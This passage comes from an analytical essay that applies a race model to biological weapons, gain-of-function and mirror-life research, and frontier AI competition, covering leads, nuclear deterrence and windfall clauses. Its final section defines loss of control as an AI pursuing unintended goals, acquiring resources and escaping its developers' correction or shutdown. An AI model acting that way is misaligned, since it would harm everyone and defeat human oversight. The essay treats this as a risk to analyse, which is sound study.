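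Later events support Cross and Carus. By 1990, after almost two decades of work, the Soviet Union had tested genetically modified agents, but its stockpiles still contained only older kinds of agent. Cross and Carus still expect small covert biological attacks, and they think an apocalyptic group might want a pandemic, though efforts to find such a group have failed.

### What happens when a team can leave

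Teams in the race model cannot leave the race, and the closest they can come is to choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, a team at full safety still beats a rival with a safety level of 0.5 in one race out of eight. A country that closes its weapons laboratories, by contrast, has no chance of winning.

The model implies that a team should stop cutting safety once it knows its only rival has left. Yet after the American withdrawal, the Soviet programme expanded and then had a fatal accident. The Soviets may have believed that the United States was still competing, or may have cared little about accidents that harmed only their own citizens.

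Letting teams leave the race may also make the remaining group less cautious, because the governments most worried about a disaster have the strongest reason to quit. The United States, which had publicly warned of global epidemics, left in 1969, while the Soviet Union, which later concealed the deaths at Sverdlovsk, stayed. Withdrawal stopped accidents in American weapons laboratories, but it could not protect Americans from a contagious agent that escaped from a Soviet one.

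Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes every team enters the race. They suggest a version in which states choose how much to spend and may do best by staying out. Most countries never tried to build biological weapons, which supports this suggestion. A model that assumes every team competes can overestimate the number of competitors when the prize is small, and it can't explain why some leave and others stay.

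### The five questions

1. **How much does the winner gain over the loser?** Very little, at least for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had the field largely to itself after 1969 and gained no visible military advantage. A weapon that spared its user could be worth more.

2. **Does a disaster harm all the competitors alike?** An anthrax release mainly harms people near the laboratory. A contagious agent could spread to every competitor and to countries that never had a programme.

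3. **Does cutting safety buy speed?** Soviet biologists reportedly thought so, but there is little evidence about how much time they saved. Speed was also worth less than in the race for the atomic bomb, because there was no recognisable finish.

4. **Can only the winner cause the disaster?** No. Any laboratory that handles dangerous agents can release one by accident, long before anybody has a working weapon.

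5. **How does everyone fare if nobody builds the technology?** They are probably better off, because they avoid the accidents and lose little military power. They can still develop vaccines and study disease, which the convention permits. That permission also makes cheating easier to hide, since a secret weapons programme can pass for medical research.

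## Dangerous pathogen research and mirror life

Most research on dangerous pathogens is civilian. Scientists alter viruses and bacteria to learn how diseases spread and how to prevent them, and they compete with one another for discoveries, grants and patents. This competition resembles the LessWrong commenter's bioengineering example more closely than a weapons programme does. In that example, a rival may share the winner's health and wealth unless a plague kills everyone.

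### What the winner of a scientific race gets

Academic laboratories compete mainly for priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. A laboratory that comes second loses most of the credit, but it can build on the winner's paper, and any resulting vaccine will protect its staff too. Companies compete for patents, which exclude rivals for about 20 years, but a rival can often sell a different product that does the same job. In December 2020, American regulators authorised Moderna's Covid vaccine a week after Pfizer and BioNTech's, and Moderna still earned billions of dollars from it.

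The commenter was therefore right that losers share the benefits. But the earlier calculation for bioengineering set e at 0.5, which implies that a laboratory considers a rival's success half as bad as a plague, and few scientists would agree. Suppose a laboratory values its own success at 10, a rival's at 5 and a plague at −1,000. Its enmity, e, is then 5 divided by 1,010, or about 0.005. With μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, every team chooses full safety unless there are more than 202 teams.

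In the private-information version, the risk for two teams stays at about a third even when enmity is this low. But weak teams in that version have to compete, whereas a real laboratory that can't do an experiment safely can study something else.

These numbers also apply only to a laboratory that counts the harm to everybody. As in the anthrax example, enmity is much higher for a competitor that ignores the harm to others. An institution pays the whole cost of containment, while strangers suffer most of the harm from an escape. This harm to others, which economists call an externality, gives funders and governments a reason to set safety rules even if no laboratory is racing another.

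### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mainly infects birds. By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization had counted nearly 600 human cases, more than half of them fatal. Almost all of those infected had caught the virus from birds, since it very rarely passes between people.

That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that somebody might copy the work to make a weapon. None of the ferrets that caught the viruses through the air died, so it is uncertain how deadly an escape would have been.

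An American advisory board asked both groups to leave out details that could help others repeat the experiments, but accepted revised papers about three months later. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012, and Fouchier's appeared in *Science* seven weeks later. Both groups published in leading journals and became famous, so the race had two winners, which the race model doesn't allow.

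In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government released new policies the month after the pause ended. The two leading groups stopped together, so neither lost ground to the other. They had also already finished the experiments that caused the controversy, so they gave up much less by stopping.

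Both groups received money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A funder that supports two rivals can stop both, whereas nobody had that authority over the United States and the Soviet Union. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for experiments that might make influenza or two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 and began to review such proposals case by case.

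### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Scientists call this work gain-of-function research when it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily or infecting new species. After the Covid pandemic, some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the American government tightened its rules again in 2024. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the new rules would require special review for more experiments, though not as many as the government had proposed a year earlier.

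In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter approach to dangerous gain-of-function research. The NIH then announced that it would end support for such research in countries "of concern" or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support elsewhere, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

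The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. The ban covers seven kinds of outcome, including making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work may lose federal funding for up to five years. An independent board will review borderline proposals, if possible within 90 days. The ban doesn't yet apply to privately funded research, but officials are to look for ways to control it.

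Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised these experiments, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he interprets it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather invest in safer facilities and training.

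The two sides disagree mainly about the benefits. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenges supporters to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to some of the larger promises, but it doesn't address the influenza researchers' other aim of recognising dangerous changes in wild viruses early.

Even people who want tighter rules see problems with the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Experts had made a similar complaint about the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time.

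Much depends on each agency's detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed them as paused in late November 2026, a week after the 120-day deadline for guidance.

A national ban can't stop an accident in a foreign laboratory, and neither could the American withdrawal from biological weapons. The funding ban does reach further than that withdrawal, because it also covers the good deal of research that the American government pays for abroad.

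### The 1977 influenza

The best evidence that research can start a pandemic is the 1977 outbreak of H1N1 influenza, an old virus that nobody had tried to make more dangerous. H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957, after another strain displaced it. It reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly among people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before and were largely immune. One common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people.

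Virologists compared the virus with stored samples and found that it was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses accumulate mutations every year as they pass between people, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years would have changed much more. The simplest explanation is that this virus had been kept frozen during those years.

That suggests human activity, but doesn't identify a particular laboratory. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) consider a vaccine trial that went wrong the most likely explanation, followed by a laboratory accident and then a deliberate release. An outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in 1976 had revived interest in vaccines against this family of viruses, which gave scientists a reason to take old samples out of storage. Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied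 responsibility, and nobody has produced records that would settle the question.

The race model does not describe this disaster, which involved no finished technology and no winner. Whoever released the virus may have been trying to prevent influenza. A pathogen is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it, so a laboratory can cause a pandemic whether it wins the race to publish, loses it, or repeats the experiment years later.

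### The unilateralist's curse

In the race model, teams know the risk and accept it because they want to beat their rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that doesn't require rivalry. Several people can each, acting alone, do something that would affect everyone. They all want the best outcome, but each judges separately whether the action is wise, and any of them may be mistaken. If the action is harmful, most will hold back, but whoever is most optimistic about it may go ahead.

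Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and each laboratory able to do it is careful and well-meaning but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one laboratory, the chance that somebody does the experiment is 5%. With ten laboratories that judge independently, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with thirty it is about 79%.

Enmity is zero here, so building trust between the laboratories, one of Armstrong and colleagues' remedies for a race, wouldn't help. The laboratories could instead reduce the risk by pooling their judgements. If at least six of the ten had to approve the experiment, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead would be less than one in 100,000, provided their errors were still independent. However, such a rule can also block a good idea that only a few people appreciate.

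Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 failed in much the same way, because Joliot-Curie published anyway. Joliot-Curie may also have wanted the credit. Motives are often hard to identify in real cases, because a scientist who thinks the risk is low and one who wants to beat a rival would both publish.

The influenza dispute shows how far expert judgements of risk can differ, and so why it matters a great deal who decides whether the research goes ahead. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a deadly and transmissible influenza virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would be expected less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, once in 10,000 years, is more than three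 million times as high as his.

The independent board in the 2026 American policy is a partial remedy, because it takes the final judgement away from the people who want to do the experiment. But researchers, who are the most likely to be optimistic about their own work, must still make the first decision about whether it might be dangerous enough to need the board's review. Their institution and funding agency also check, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless.

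### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids almost exclusively, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms and hope to use them in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be a complete organism, most plausibly a bacterium, built from these reversed molecules.

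Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject for officials, and its publisher, the research organisation RAND, thinks making one might be possible in ten to 30 years. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

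This prediction is based on known biology, and there are reasons it could be wrong. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have suggested that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. The most direct test would be to make the organism, which is what people worried about it want to prevent.

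In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) set out the dangers of mirror life in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. According to the Straits Times, the group's analysis changed these scientists' minds. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

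Since then scientists have met to discuss where to set limits on the research, including in Manchester in 2025 and, as kz24.news reports, in Singapore in September 2026. A footnote in the American policy of 2026 lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the kinds of research that federal agencies may not fund. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

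*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, one of the 38 authors, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. There is less agreement about how much related work to restrict. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want to ban the research or limit it heavily, while Gizmodo (2025) reports that others don't want regulators to ignore its possible benefits.

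*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a strategy proposed by RAND, reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a working mirror cell. RAND's researchers think somebody might go ahead because they reject the warning, think they can contain the organism, or want a weapon. The first two cases are examples of the unilateralist's curse. The researchers recommend that the United States work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race that doesn't yet exist.

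### Why was restraint easier for mirror life?

The influenza researchers paused for a year and then resumed. After more than a decade of changing rules, they still disagree about whether to do the work. Leading researchers on mirror life proposed giving up the goal altogether. Several things could explain this difference, and the influenza case helps test each one.

**Mirror life offers a small prize.** The scientists who published the warning in *Science* told the US National Academies (2025) that mirror bacteria would have "limited practical benefit". Chemists can make the useful products, mirror molecules, without a living organism. If the molecules alone provide nine-tenths of the benefit, the organism adds only the remaining tenth, and a builder should accept only about a tenth of the risk that the full benefit would justify. Altered influenza viruses have no such obvious substitute,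 at least according to the scientists who study them. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a small prize doesn't guarantee restraint, especially when decision-makers believe the prize is larger.

**Nobody was close to creating mirror life.** A scientist who gives up the work today won't lose the discovery to a rival next month. This probably made it easier to stop, but it wasn't essential for a temporary halt, because the two influenza groups were nearly level and still stopped together. It is unclear whether they would have stopped before finishing their experiments.

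Biologists warned about mirror life at least a decade before anyone could make it, whereas the public argument about H5N1 began when the altered viruses already existed. But an early warning alone is not enough, because influenza researchers had one too. Wain-Hobson notes that most of the seven categories in the 2026 American policy had appeared in the Fink Report, an American study of risky biology published in 2004. The H5N1 experiments still went ahead seven years after that report.

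**Few laboratories could build a mirror bacterium.** Doing so would take large investments and several technical advances, so a small group of authors could include many of the leading researchers. Agreements are easier to reach in a small field, and the influenza pause also began with only 39 signatures. But the size of the field doesn't explain why the influenza pause ended after a year while the agreement on mirror life was meant to last.

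The small prize and the early warning probably mattered most, and they reinforced each other. When Fouchier and Kawaoka paused, their laboratories had staff, grants and unfinished projects that depended on the research. A ban on mirror life would have ended much less existing work, and chemists could still make mirror molecules. Two cases are too few to separate these causes confidently.

The restraint over mirror life is also mostly untested. Scientists can't yet make a mirror organism, so they have given up little by keeping their promise not to. The promise will become harder to keep if the remaining technical problems get easier, or if somebody finds a valuable use that requires a mirror organism rather than just mirror molecules.

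### The five questions

1. **How much does the winner gain over the loser?** Usually not much. The second laboratory can often publish too, and everyone can use the results. Enmity is very low for a laboratory that counts the full harm of a pandemic, but it can be much higher for one that counts only its own losses.

2. **Does a disaster harm all the competitors alike?** A pandemic would reach every competitor's country, though the old, the poor and those without immunity would suffer most. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, they could harm much of the living world, which would be as complete a shared loss as the ignition of the atmosphere.

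3. **Does cutting safety buy speed?** It probably does, since containment and outside review both take time. There is no good evidence that either H5N1 group neglected precautions in order to publish before the other.

4. **Can only the winner cause the disaster?** No. Any laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen can release it, and the 1977 influenza probably came from work that was part of no race. The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger when laboratories decide separately which experiments are worth the risk.

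5. **How does everyone fare if nobody builds the technology?** Without mirror life, people would lose little, because they could still have most of the useful molecules. The answer for altered influenza viruses depends on an unresolved dispute about whether they provide warnings or treatments that scientists couldn't get from studying natural ones.

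## Frontier AI: how much the winner gains

A mirror bacterium would offer its maker very little, and the first atomic bomb gave the United States a lead of only four years. But some people think the first company or country to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. If they are right, losing this race would be much worse than losing the earlier ones, and enmity (e) would be higher.

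Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Today's systems give nobody that kind of power, but people disagree about whether future ones would.

### The case for a decisive lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a numerical example of how an intelligence explosion could begin. In it, an AI does world-class AI research about 100 times as fast as a person. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together do as many hours of work as a million people. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

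The ability to copy AI matters as much as speed. A scientist takes decades to raise and train, but an owner can copy a trained AI as soon as there are chips to run it on. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has.

The same AI could also improve many weapons at once, along with the economy that pays for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". They distinguish two levels of advantage:

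- **Subnuclear dominance.** The leader can overpower its rivals with new drones, say, or a cyberattack that suddenly destroys their infrastructure. The rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
- **Strategic monopoly.** The leader can neutralise nuclear weapons too, perhaps by tracking every submarine or shooting down every missile. Its rivals are then at its mercy.

Suppose a government in the race model has an enmity of 0.3 if the winner gets only subnuclear dominance and 0.9 if the winner gets a strategic monopoly. If it thinks a monopoly has probability p, its enmity is 0.3 + 0.6p. With two such governments, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, neither cuts safety unless p exceeds one-third. At p = 1, the risk of disaster is 44%.

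Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend trying for a monopoly. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to one, and they compare the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence.

### Why some writers use the term DSA-AI

Mateusz, who worked on the subject at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, coined the term DSA-AI for AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Unlike terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which describe a system's capabilities, DSA-AI describes what the system would do for its owner. He wanted a name for the promise of such an advantage, which drives calls for an AI race. Nuclear and biological weapons don't offer this promise, since nobody expects them to guarantee complete world domination.

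He breaks the argument for an American race into four claims:

1. DSA-AI is possible in principle.
2. It would be good for the United States to get it first.
3. The United States could build it in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying to build it is the best American option even after allowing for how other countries would react.

Mateusz thinks people who favour racing usually argue for the fourth claim and take the other three for granted. He doubts the third. He points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. China is much stronger than any of those opponents. He concludes that DSA-AI is probably not achievable now, and that a failed attempt could leave both countries in a standoff like the nuclear one. He would rather they reduced the competition and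 found ways to verify each other's promises.

The wars are good evidence that a powerful country can't easily run a hostile one, but weaker evidence about a leader with a narrower aim, such as stopping a rival from building its own AI. Mateusz was also writing in early 2025, and doubts about what was achievable then don't rule out DSA-AI in the 2030s.

His conclusion also doesn't settle the level of enmity in the race model, because that depends on how much the loser would lose. A government could dread losing a race for AI even if nobody could win world domination.

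### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

James Fearon doubts that AI could give anybody a strategic monopoly over a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leader in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are very unlikely.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87%. If the attacker's chance rises to 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives is still 18%.

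The defender could also adapt by building decoys and disconnecting its nuclear control systems from outside networks. If the leader learned to shoot down every missile, the defender could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or send them by underwater drone. Superior intelligence also doesn't make everything predictable. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the result in advance.

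Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do for a weak country. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

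Nuclear deterrence limits the winner's gains less than it may seem to. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that its rival considers less than vital. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an arsenal doesn't stop a country from falling behind economically. The defender also needs time to adapt, so a very sudden advance would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

Governments may not believe Fearon even if he is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a monopoly has high enmity, as did the scientists who feared a German bomb.

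### How long do leads last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI published the analysis on 2 July 2026, so it excludes later models.

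The leaders are also close together. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3, 156.6 and 157.7 in Epoch AI's data. The margin of error for Anthropic's model runs from 152.4 to 163.1, which includes the other two scores, so the order at the top is uncertain. The median also describes models rather than companies, and a company stays in front when its new model overtakes its old one.

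Open-weight models are just behind the leaders. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, although faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap was about seven months.

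Test scores also don't always show how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open model that caused a stir in January 2025. By August 2026, they thought two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the tasks, including programming, that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

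### Theft, rediscovery and slow adoption

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that even a decisive technological lead may be temporary, because a rival can steal the model or make the same discovery independently. A thief who copies a model's weights has the same model as its owner, whereas territory stays with the army that occupies it. In *AI 2027*, a forecast that Mateusz cites, China is about six months behind the United States until it steals an American model's weights in early 2027.

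Someone who stole a model would still need the chips to run 10,000 copies of it, so a leader with far more chips could stay ahead after a theft. As part of his strategy, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to block their adversaries' access to chips while building up a lead. Mateusz expects China to become less dependent on foreign chips over time, which would leave the United States only a short period to use its advantage.

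The leader may also be slow to use what it has invented. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is worth little until there are factories to build it and the armed forces learn to use it. Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt advanced AI widely. He adds that China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy their work and use it better.

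Forecasts of AI-driven superweapons often skip these steps. In an article summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that many predictions about futuristic technology consider how capable AI will become but not how hard the technology is to build. The objection applies more strongly to missile defences and submarine detectors than to cyberattacks, which need little new hardware.

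### What a short lead could be worth later

Recent leads in AI have been short, and people did most AI research during that period. We can't infer from this record how much a lead of the same length would be worth if AI took over that research.

Suppose two countries make progress at the same rate, with one seven months behind. The leader then builds AI that speeds up its research tenfold. In the seven months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old rate. The rival then speeds up too and remains seven months behind on the calendar, but that gap now represents nearly six years of progress at the old rate. A seven-week lead would grow to 70 weeks in the same way.

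The value of a short lead depends on what the leader can do before the rival catches up. Seven months might be enough to plan and carry out a cyberattack but not to build a missile defence. If research soon reached a limit, the rival would catch up quickly. A short lead could therefore be decisive only if AI progress sped up sharply, kept going and produced something the leader could use at once.

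AI appears to be taking over more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Epoch AI found that on about 8% of working days, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool added code that would have taken very high effort, up from about 2% a year earlier.

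If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly. The last few tasks that need people can therefore hold back the whole process, and automating them can speed it up abruptly. AI also seems to have trouble learning from experience, a useful skill for a researcher. When Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, it found little evidence of such learning.

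Cunningham and others have found that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. In a simple model, each advance in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further advance r times as large. If r is 0.5, the advances shrink and add up to twice the first one (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A modest rise in r could therefore greatly increase total progress, and the present rate of progress is a poor guide to whether r will rise.

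### Companies and governments run different races

The 17 changes of lead mostly concern a race between companies. When an Anthropic model overtakes an OpenAI one, the American government loses nothing. Since 2023 every model to reach the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. More recent scores suggest a similar gap. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

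A company that comes second can usually still sell its product, as Moderna did with its Covid vaccine, so its enmity should be low. But for a company that judges outcomes only by money and would go bankrupt if it lost the race, a disaster is no worse than losing. Its enmity is 1, even if the people who run it would be horrified by the disaster.

A government that loses the race could become subordinate to a foreign power, and bankruptcy law would not limit its losses as it does a company's. It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments are racing. In early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement that China's leaders wanted AI that would give them a decisive strategic advantage (DSA-AI), and thought they were mostly interested in particular uses of AI. If so, an American project to beat China to DSA-AI could start a race between the two governments.

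The two races also affect each other. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress. A government can restrain all the companies on its territory, much as the NIH could stop both H5N1 groups, but it is less willing to do so when it fears a foreign rival.

A company's lead also isn't automatically its government's lead. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use advanced AI owned by a private laboratory. That doubt would make them expect to lose less if an American company won.

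### Sharing the prize

If the prize is money, competitors can make losing less painful by agreeing to share it. One way is a windfall clause, an advance promise to donate extremely large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Bova and colleagues added it to the race model.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let d be how bad a company considers the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

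- The winner's payoff after a safe success falls from 1 to 1 − τd.
- A loser's payoff becomes (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).
- The difference between the two is (1 − τ)e.

Dividing this difference by the winner's payoff gives the new enmity:

(1 − τ)e/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, with e = 1 and d = 0.4, a pledge of half the prize lowered enmity to 0.625. For two companies with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, this pledge cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 20%. If they pledge 62.5% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls to zero.

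The larger pledge also raises each company's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.56. The winner gives away most of the prize, but the prize is certain to survive. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company is bound unless its rivals are too.

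A company so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway gains nothing by signing a windfall clause, and a winner with enough power could disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay. The clause is therefore most believable when the winner gains an ordinary commercial fortune and least believable when it gains a decisive strategic advantage, where the loser has most to fear.

Governments would find sharing harder still, because they cannot divide military dominance as they could divide profits. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy. This could lower the enmity of a country that mainly wants medicines and economic growth. But a rival government that had to stop competing in return might see the offer as a defeat.

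### If nobody builds it

Dasdan contrasts nuclear weapons, which have only military value, with AI, which has both military and economic value. If competitors all stay out of the AI race, they therefore give up economic gains as well as military ones.

Suppose two equally matched governments each value their own nuclear victory at +10, the other's at −10, a world without the weapon at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. A perfectly safe race is worth 0 to each on average, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Any risk of catastrophe makes the race worse than a world without the weapon.

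Now suppose each side values its own success with AI at +100 and its rival's at +60, since people everywhere would benefit from better medicine and cheaper goods. Their enmity is 40 divided by 1,100, or about 0.04. A safe race is worth 80 to each side on average, and each would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 7.4% rather than go without AI. Large peaceful benefits therefore make a race less hostile but also harder to call off, because both sides will accept more risk to get them.

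It is also hard to ban military AI while keeping the peaceful benefits of the technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without building a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far it has enriched its uranium. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's economic and military secrets to check an agreement.

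However, governments could forgo superintelligence and still keep existing kinds of AI. Just as mirror molecules could supply most of the benefits of mirror life, existing AI might supply many of the benefits of superintelligence. If those benefits were worth 60 of the 80 in this example, the governments should accept a risk of only about 1.9% to get the rest. A temporary pause would sacrifice even less than a permanent ban, because it would only delay the remaining benefits.

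## Frontier AI: shared loss and the pressure to cut safety

The race model assumes that a disaster ruins every team, whichever team caused it. Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear bomb would have done that, but the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk did not. AI could cause either kind of disaster.

### Which AI disasters would harm everyone?

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, gives a common argument for why this could be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, so a superintelligent system might keep acquiring them in ways that harm everyone. It would have no particular reason to spare the company or country that built it, so they would share the loss.

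Other AI harms would fall on fewer people. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists several, from new weapons of mass destruction to biased decisions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that a race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy.

| Harm | Who would suffer |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over a superintelligent system | Everyone, including its developer |
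| A contagious pathogen designed with AI | Potentially every country |
| War between great powers | Both sides, and neutral countries if the war became nuclear |
| An AI that cuts off hospitals while balancing a power grid | Patients in the area |
| Biased decisions and loss of privacy | The people whose data the system uses |
| A government that uses AI to weaken democracy | Its citizens, though its leaders may gain |

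The last harm fits the race model least, because the people who decide to race might benefit from it. Loss of control can also be local if the system is weak enough for people to stop. The rest of this comparison covers the extreme case, which most models of an AI race assume.

### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

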